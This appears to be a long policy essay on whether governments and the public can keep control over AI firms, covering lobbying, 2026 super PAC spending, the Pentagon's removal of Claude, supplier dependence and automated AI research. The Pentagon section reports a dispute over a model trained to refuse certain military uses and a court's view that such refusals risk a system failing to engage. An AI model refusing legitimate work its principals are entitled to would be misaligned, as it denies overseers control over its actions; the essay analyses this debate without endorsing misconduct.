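Public attention changes who gets involved in an issue. In the Enron scandal, the public suddenly learned about conflicts of interest at accounting firms, a subject that had previously interested almost no one. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, an issue this prominent attracts politicians who see an opportunity and gives journalists a reason to learn the technical details. The public may then demand solutions that business leaders dislike, and the leaders' old methods of influence stop working.

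This is a serious problem for premise 2. If Culpepper is right, a firm's influence can fall in a year when its revenue triples, because growth exposes more voters to its products, data centres and mistakes.

Some large technology companies may be an exception. Culpepper and another political scientist, Kathleen Thelen, argue in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020) that the loyalty of everyday users gives platform companies such as Amazon and Google a source of power that older industries lacked. A politician who threatens a popular service risks angering its users, so public attention can protect the firm. Culpepper and Thelen expect this protection to weaken when people start to think as citizens and not just as customers, for example after a scandal over personal data.

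Loyal users give AI firms political protection for some of their products. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may well object to a law that makes it worse. But an insurance customer whose claim an AI system has rejected never chose that system and has no loyalty to its maker. The loyal user is the insurer, which can lobby but has few votes. So when a firm sells AI to other organizations, its users may protect it less against public anger than shoppers protect Amazon.

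Culpepper's theory also gives outsiders a reason to worry, because AI-driven organizational change looks much more like takeover law than like a scandal. Voters can see a data centre from the road, but few will follow a dispute over how many claims a human manager has to review. Even if anger about data centres helps to pass a broad AI law, officials still have to write definitions, reporting rules and exemptions after most voters have stopped watching. A new industry with good lobbyists could lose the public argument and still get favourable terms at that stage. Firms can also try to change how salient a subject is. According to *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a 2021 journal issue on Culpepper's theory, people construct salience, rather than it being a fixed property of a subject.

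### The AI industry's revenue and lobbyists

OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it close to $70 billion, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. Anthropic's figure passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). These figures are unaudited, and annualized revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, not a full year's actual sales. Even if the figures are wrong by billions of dollars, both companies have become very large very quickly.

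At this scale, money no longer limits what the firms can do in politics. The $54 million that the main anti-regulation network spent on the 2026 elections was less than 0.1% of the revenue that Axios attributed to OpenAI alone. The industry could already afford to spend ten times as much, so it would gain little from being able to spend thirty times as much. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about future political spending from further revenue growth.

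Lobbying on AI began to grow before most of this revenue arrived. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry hired 85 per cent of them. That share is close to normal, since businesses paid for 87 per cent of all US lobbying in 2019, according to Cowgill and colleagues. In the European Union, 77 per cent of the AI meetings that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with the AI industry.

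Wei and colleagues also held 17 interviews about industry influence in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from Congress, universities and think tanks. They left out people who worked for the developers of general-purpose AI. They studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, a company that persuades a legislator to fix a badly drafted clause has influenced the law without capturing it. Most interviewees didn't think US AI policy reflected capture at that point, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules, or none at all. Only three discussed the more familiar theory that large firms seek strict rules to keep out competitors.

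Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, or steered the conversation towards technical detail. One former congressional staffer compared this to arguing about military statistics with the military, which knows far more of them and can always produce new ones. Direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence through universities in 10, and control over information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important, though a fifth expected them to matter later.

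These opinions come from a small group at an early date and can't show how much any of the methods changed a law. But they closely match what Culpepper would expect when voters aren't paying attention. The industry relied on expertise, access and deference and had little need for elections. By 2026 its investors and executives were spending tens of millions of dollars on campaigns. They may simply have had more money, or they may have concluded that private persuasion would no longer be enough. In the second case, the spending is a sign that the industry's quieter influence was weakening.

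### Two super PAC networks in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 congressional elections, AI companies, executives and investors funded groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that wants light federal regulation, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which wants stricter rules, received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. The table's figures come from two news organizations: spending and results from NDTV Profit, and money raised before the election from Scripps News.

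| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Two of Leading the Future's 48 races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. The $63 million is Public First's own figure.

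Other reports give different totals, mostly because they count different things. Leading the Future announced early on that donors had pledged $140 million, Scripps News found $125 million in federal records, and the network is known to have spent $54 million. NDTV Profit says that Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2026 and backed out of giving another $25 million. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, a Politico article (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), says that he and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. The $50 million covers two people and more than one recipient, so it doesn't mean that the cancelled gift went through.

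Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's state law on AI. He lost, and blamed AI "oligarchs". But the side that spent more also lost, since Public First put $15 million into supporting Bores, so his defeat doesn't show that the industry can end the career of a legislator who regulates AI. One primary can't settle whether the attacks worked or whether Bores would have lost anyway, and Leech and colleagues' near-even split between rich and poor sides is a good reason not to read much into it.

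The victory had other downsides for the network. It mobilized people who wanted AI regulation, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped his second donation. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

In the general election both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly, and Leading the Future mostly supported people in seats that looked safe. The main exception was in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent heavily there to save Darline Graham, a Republican senator, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat whose platform included stronger protection for children online. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending on Graham at more than $4.1 million, and Miller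 and colleagues put it at $4.8 million. The evidence allows little more precision than a range of $4 million to $5 million, because the higher figure covers two campaign arms and may also run to a later date.

Larger sums from other technology donors did no better in contested races. Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly all the statewide races. Both this and Graham's defeat happened in a very good year for Democrats, so neither result was a vote on AI alone. Miller and colleagues quote several people who treat the results as votes on AI, but most of those people lead pro-regulation groups or had just won election as Democrats. The losses do show that tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars could not protect candidates from a strong national swing toward the other party.

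### What a winning percentage leaves out

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of the time and Public First's won 59 per cent. These win rates are very weak evidence of which network had more influence, because a group could also achieve a high rate by endorsing 48 favourites in safe seats and giving them nothing. To measure the effect of the money, researchers would have to compare candidates who got it with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't. Public First also concentrated its money more, spending about $3.7 million per candidate it backed, compared with about $1.1 million for Leading the Future, although both averages include money spent against opponents.

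A donor may back a safe candidate to gain access later, in which case the vote share doesn't matter. Early signs of candidates' loyalty are mixed. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from the network, stressed innovation and competitiveness after the election, which is close to the network's position. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI could "destroy our kids". In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Politicians can evidently accept the help and still disagree with their donors, at least when their voters are worried about AI.

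Public First's results complicate premise 2 in another way. Two of its winners, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, had written far-reaching state AI laws and will now sit in Congress. That is a gain for people who want to regulate frontier AI firms, and one of those firms, Anthropic, helped pay for it. In 2026 the two best-funded networks opposed each other, whereas the premise treats the industry's influence as a single force against outside control. This division gives outsiders a wealthy ally but also makes them dependent on it, since Anthropic could stop paying or support only the rules that suit it. If the companies later agree on a position, most of this opposing money could disappear at once.

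The largest effect of the Bores campaign may be to deter other legislators from proposing AI regulation, which election results would not show. For example, a state legislator who plans to run for Congress might have a draft bill that would require companies to report which decisions they have handed to AI systems. After seeing what happened in Manhattan, she might work on housing instead. The industry would have won without a vote or a lobbying meeting that had to be reported, and the study of 98 issues would not have detected it. Researchers could look for this deterrence by comparing the bills that legislators introduced before and after June 2026. If it happened, the drop in AI bills should be sharpest among legislators who hope for higher office and smallest among those about to retire.

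Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members of Congress will be "much more frightened" of voters on AI than of pro-AI spending. Exit polls and local votes against data centres make that plausible for the most visible AI issues. It's much less plausible for the reporting bill, which few voters would hear about.

The industry also has an easier task than its opponents. A federal AI law has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, while a firm that wants no law only has to stop it at one of those points. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. The network can therefore lose its most expensive races and the support of most of the public, and still block a law as long as 41 senators agree with it.

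## Governments' dependence on AI firms and the Pentagon's removal of Claude

Lobbying and election money affect whether a government passes a rule, but even after passing one, a government may not dare to enforce it against a supplier whose system it needs, because it would share the harm from any penalty. If a benefits agency suspends the software that handles half its claims, the maker loses a customer, and the agency loses half its capacity until it finds a replacement. A supplier that expects officials to avoid that loss has less reason to comply.

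Premise 3, that governments come to depend on the firms' systems, covers three kinds of dependence. Operational dependence means a public body can't do its work without the system. Expertise dependence means officials need the firm to tell them what the technology can do and whether it is safe. Economic dependence means growth, tax revenue and share prices depend on AI investment, so a rule that hurts the firms also hurts voters. Finding a second supplier reduces operational dependence, but it does little to reduce expertise dependence and doesn't change economic dependence.

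The clearest test of how much a government's operations depend on an AI firm came in 2026, when the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, removed Anthropic's AI model Claude from its systems.

### A dispute over two uses

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. At the height of the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute and sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting process for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the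 Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

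The department replied that the law already forbade mass surveillance of Americans and that its own policies restricted autonomous weapons, so it saw no need to repeat either limit in a contract. It also objected in principle to a vendor inserting itself into the chain of command. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had told him that the department would have to call in real time to ask for an exception. The department offered to acknowledge the existing laws and policies in writing, but Anthropic said the accompanying legal language let the military disregard them.

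Both positions have some merit. A commander can't plan operations that depend on a tool that may refuse a task, and a company doesn't answer to voters for military decisions. But the laws and policies that determine what "all lawful uses" means can change. A supplier that has tested its product also has a legitimate reason to refuse jobs it thinks the product is unfit for.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain the model without restrictions. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires, so threatening to use it treated Anthropic as indispensable even though he was also threatening to label the company a danger.

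Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as Defense. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

### Removing Claude during a war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order. By then Claude was part of Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform the Pentagon uses to organize intelligence. According to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. The week the Pentagon formally declared Claude a risk, *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it's deemed firm a supply-chain risk*, by Bloomberg's Manson and Eastland, cited people who called Claude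 central to the operations against Iran.

Replacements came quickly, with OpenAI announcing a deal for classified work on the day of Trump's order. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Google, xAI and six other technology companies had agreements covering classified systems by 1 May. In June, MeriTalk reported, Michael said the department had completed about two-thirds of the move away from Claude. In September he put it at about 90 per cent. On 5 October, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the original six-month deadline, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

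Accounts of the last stage conflict. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources, including former defence officials and contractors, said the department was still using Claude around the end of September for intelligence and in operations against Iran. They said people used it in Maven, among other places.

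The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the BBC didn't specify which of the late uses ran through Maven, and Michael said that a tenth of the work remained. But they can't both be right if Claude was still active in Maven. Michael had an interest in describing a smooth departure, while several of the BBC's sources spoke anonymously. Which account is right affects how much dependence the case reveals. Replacing Claude in its most important military role took about five months at most if Michael is right, but seven if the BBC's sources meant Maven, in which case the department missed its own deadline on that system.

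Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The contrast fits an explanation from Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former defence official. She told the BBC that AI tools are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove once they are integrated.

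### Two courts and two statutes

The department designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
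| Why the department acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |

Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The department had praised the company and given it high-level clearances for two years while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

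The D.C. Circuit treated the same events as a contract dispute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority observed that the Pentagon had never retaliated during Anthropic's years of safety advocacy. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse tasks was manipulation, even if Anthropic had "noble intentions" (RedState, *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

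The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, in a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

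Both rulings remain in force, so the department may exclude Claude from its systems and contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The appeals ruling increases the state's authority over suppliers while those suppliers are growing. National Law Review points out that, on the court's reasoning, the government could designate almost any software company, for example because the company can cut off customers who don't pay. This is evidence against a steady decline in outsiders' power, but the power belongs to one outsider, the executive branch, which used it in this case to try to remove a company's safety limits.

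### Leaving a supplier without changing it

The department removed a deeply integrated supplier in about seven months, during a war, which counts against strong operational dependence on a single firm. The financial cost of the move and the time lost are less clear, and Michael gave no figure for either. He said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster, but he was defending his own policy.

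The department could drop Claude because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and within weeks several were signing contracts. The case therefore provides evidence about the government's leverage over one firm but little about its leverage over the industry.

The department's departure also did not make Anthropic drop either limit, so by a strict definition the department showed more independence from the company than leverage over it. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it because they were worried about being associated with it. But Military Times reported that Anthropic also claimed more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in the first week of March. Its valuation was $380 billion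 at the time of the designation and had reportedly passed $900 billion when the D.C. Circuit ruled.

These figures understate what the government could have done. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors was by far the harshest measure, but it lasted less than a month before Judge Lin suspended it. During the California case, the government conceded that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have given way if the full ban had stayed in place.

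Anthropic also had leverage, because for months it refused to grant terms that the department wanted while the department had no other frontier model on its classified networks. Anthropic lost most of its power to set conditions once OpenAI signed a deal. OpenAI said that it had sought similar protections, and it later had to amend its agreement, but Anthropic's refusal could no longer determine whether the military had a frontier model for classified work.

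Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's most advanced technology. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute. In June the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them 18 days later. A government may be able to replace a firm's model for most tasks and still want it for the few it does best.

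Changing suppliers also did nothing to reduce expertise dependence. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Justice Department lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model, so the same concern applies to its replacements.

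Officials have some ability to check Claude themselves. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests. The government never explained why these tests would miss a hidden bias, so we can't tell from the case how good they are. A government that wants to rely less on firms' assurances needs its own specialists and test facilities, and it can't get those by signing a contract with another AI firm.

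### Buying from several suppliers

Michael himself thought the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, even without its dispute with Anthropic, because the leading model changes so often. He wanted it to buy from several firms instead. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin had already done this, and it expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because no part of its work depended on a single vendor.

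Suppose four suppliers each handle a quarter of an agency's AI work, and each could take over another's share. Dropping one disrupts at most a quarter of the work, so the agency can credibly threaten to drop it. But if all four refuse to accept a safety rule, all the work is still at risk. Buying from several suppliers protects the agency against one firm's refusal, price rise or technical failure, but not against the industry acting together.

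This flexibility requires the agency to test several models and keep its data and software working with each. It also gives the agency more power over every contract term, including terms that protect the public. An agency that wants weaker safeguards can ask each firm in turn until one agrees. To gain leverage over the industry as a whole, an agency would also need a way to work without frontier models, such as simpler software or trained staff. That becomes harder if past automation has left it dependent on those models.

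### Microsoft's customers in Washington and Europe

Governments have depended on software suppliers for decades and have sometimes won changes from a supplier without dropping it. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft could have prevented the break-in and that its security culture needed an overhaul. The State Department had detected the theft using detailed activity logs that it paid extra for. Under government pressure, Microsoft made such logs available to more customers at no extra charge, and federal agencies kept using its email.

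A security failure can even deepen dependence. ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited time after a 2021 White House meeting about cyberattacks. Former employees said the company expected agencies to start paying when the offer ended, because removing the upgrades would be costly and troublesome.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has estimated the cost of switching away from Microsoft. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software and was also replacing Microsoft's office programs. In December 2025 its digital ministry expected to save over €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million that year. By the ministry's estimates, the switch would pay for itself within a year, but these may leave out the time staff spent learning new programs. Some specialist applications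 still required Microsoft's software.

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found that the European Commission's use of the cloud service Microsoft 365 broke data-protection law. It ordered the Commission to stop certain data transfers by December. The Commission kept using the service, but it and Microsoft changed their contract and practices, and in July 2025 the regulator found that the Commission now complied. This is closer to leverage than the Pentagon's removal of Claude, because the supplier changed its conduct. But the regulator asked for limited changes that Microsoft could make while keeping a valuable customer. A demand that threatened the product itself would have been a much harder test of the Commission's dependence.

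### When the economy depends on AI investment

A government can't escape economic dependence by changing supplier. AI accounts for about 3.6 per cent of the US economy and will receive almost $1 trillion of investment in 2026, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). If a rule cut AI activity by a tenth and nothing replaced it, the economy would directly lose about 0.36 per cent of its output. Voters might notice a loss of that size, but it would not by itself cause a deep recession.

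Debt and share prices could make the damage much larger. AI firms owe trillions of dollars, much of it to lightly regulated private lenders, according to a draft House resolution quoted in Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. On 20 November, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell by more than 12 per cent after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining possible accounting problems at the company, according to Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*. Anyone whose pension fund held Nvidia shares lost money too. The regulator had begun its examination anyway, so economic exposure makes enforcement more painful without necessarily preventing it.

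Some members of Congress want to rule out a rescue of AI firms in advance. On 29 October Maxine Waters, Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a non-binding resolution against bailing out insolvent AI firms. It opposes emergency lending, capital injections and golden parachutes for executives, and calls for federal help to go to workers, retirees and low-income communities. Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a similar measure in the Senate. The idea also has some conservative support. Townhall's opinion article *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that investors examine companies more carefully when they don't expect a rescue.

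If lenders expect a bailout, they will lend more cheaply, and the industry will grow larger and harder to abandon. A promise to refuse help can stop this only if lenders believe Congress would keep it during a crash. A non-binding resolution gives them little reason to believe that, even though Democrats will have a majority in Congress from January 2027.

Governments can also support an industry without announcing a rescue. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, an opinion article by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation, tax relief or protection from competition. The article counts as covert support both a bill on building permits that the Senate passed in November and a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity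 incidents. Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argued in 2025 that long-term government contracts already protect AI firms against a fall in private demand, according to Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry*.

If these writers are right, economic dependence is already weakening the rules. But an administration that preferred light regulation from the start might have taken the same steps without any fear of a crash. Better evidence would be a case in which officials wanted a strict rule but dropped it for fear of hurting the markets.

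OpenAI has offered the US government a 5 per cent stake. The Townhall article on bailouts raises the concern that a government which owned part of a firm would not let it fail. As a shareholder, the government would also lose money from any rule that reduced the firm's value, while a 5 per cent stake would give it few votes to influence the firm.

Governments' economic dependence on AI firms did not protect Anthropic from the Pentagon's ban in the spring of 2026. In April the D.C. Circuit described the ban's likely damage as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so the same ban today would also cost those investors money.

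## Whether automated work can be undone

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace one AI model with others. Replacing AI with people is different, because the organization needs staff who can still do the work. According to Premise 4, this becomes harder as automation continues. The most detailed public figures on how far automation has gone come from the frontier AI firms, which use their own models to develop new ones.

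### Measures of automation inside AI firms

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human in the loop). Anthropic says Claude "leads" work at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

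The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A model that judges its own contribution could overstate or understate it. The size of the jump also depends on where the thresholds between levels are set. If supervisors became slightly less involved in many tasks that were already close to AL4, the share that Claude "leads" could rise steeply without a large change in any one task.

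Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share is measured in lines of code, which are a better measure of quantity than of quality. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Google's figure is older and uses a looser test than authorship. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30 per cent of the company's new code involved people accepting suggestions from AI.

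OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a failed approach counts as much as a day spent on a successful one. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, since human interns need help too, but whether the company has reached its goal depends heavily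 on how it defines an intern.

All these companies decide what to measure, how to measure it and when to publish, and they have an interest in looking advanced to investors and responsible to regulators. Staff surveys don't solve the problem. Anthropic polled 130 employees in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as they would without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, criticized similar evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated survey answers.

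Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic says other companies could reproduce its index with third-party validation. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees' access. For now, premise 1 holds in a limited sense. Outsiders know much more about automation inside these firms than they did a year ago, but almost all of that information comes from the firms.

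The figures also measure how much work AI does, but not how hard it would be to take that work back. OpenAI provides a little evidence on the effect of restricting a system. In August 2026 it tightened security around its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved most of that power to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. A rule that restricts one model may therefore barely reduce a firm's total AI research.

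### Arthur's model of lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (W. Brian Arthur, 1989) shows how early choices can settle which technology everyone uses. Two systems, A and B, each become more useful as more people adopt them, for example because suppliers improve them with experience. Suppose each new user is equally likely to prefer A or B, always by 5 units, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a system's value. Once A leads by more than 50 adopters, its lead is worth more than 5 units, so even users who prefer B choose A, and the lead keeps growing. Chance alone will eventually give one system such a lead, after about 2,600 adopters on average.

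The cost of changing the outcome rises with A's lead over B. When A is 100 adopters ahead, a government would have to pay 5 units to get the next person who prefers B to choose it. When A is 200 ahead, the government would have to pay 15.

Lock-in does harm if the losing system would have turned out better. In another of Arthur's examples, system A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while system B starts at 4 and gains 3. Users who consider only the current value all choose A. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, but B would have been worth 34 after the same number.

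The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that people often get locked into an inferior technology. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) re-examines the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived even though August Dvorak had designed a better one. They found that Dvorak himself was involved in producing much of the evidence for his keyboard, and that a US government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use it. *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) argues that lock-in is an economic failure only if a better choice was available and people could have known it at the time. When there is such a choice, someone can usually make money by helping users switch.

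Arthur's second example can be used to estimate the cost of waiting. Suppose a company owns B and pays each new user just enough to choose it over A. If nobody has adopted A yet, the company has to pay the first 20 users a total of 63 units, after which B attracts users without payments and the company can start charging for it. If A already has 100 adopters, the same campaign costs about 435 units, almost seven times as much. It might still be profitable, which supports Liebowitz and Margolis.

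Their objection is weaker when the harm falls on people who don't choose the technology. They ask whether users are stuck with something they would pay to escape. An insurer that saves money with an automated claims department isn't stuck in that sense, even if its customers get worse settlements, so no rival supplier can profit by persuading it to bring people back. A regulator who orders it to bring them back will still face the cost of rebuilding the department. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if the harmful lock-in Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind is rare. The premise depends on whether rebuilding gets more expensive over time, and much of that expense comes from lost skills.

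### Lost skills and reversed decisions

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish medical centres. The centres had begun using AI in late 2021 to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After that, doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they later examined without it. One possible explanation is that people who get used to a system's prompts pay less attention when they work without them.

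The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. For example, the centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, and the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Detection with AI was about 25 per cent, also below the earlier rate without it. Since AI usually raises detection in controlled trials, the patients or the working conditions may have changed too. The study also didn't follow doctors who stopped using AI, so it can't show whether or how quickly their detection rate would have recovered, which matters more for premise 4 than the size of the initial drop.

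A randomized experiment from 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gives firmer evidence about learning. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, mostly junior ones, to complete programming tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave some of them an AI assistant. The engineers with AI weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. A short session with one library can't show what happens over a career. But the result suggests that automation can reduce an organization's skills even if its experienced staff forget nothing, because newcomers learn less while doing their work.

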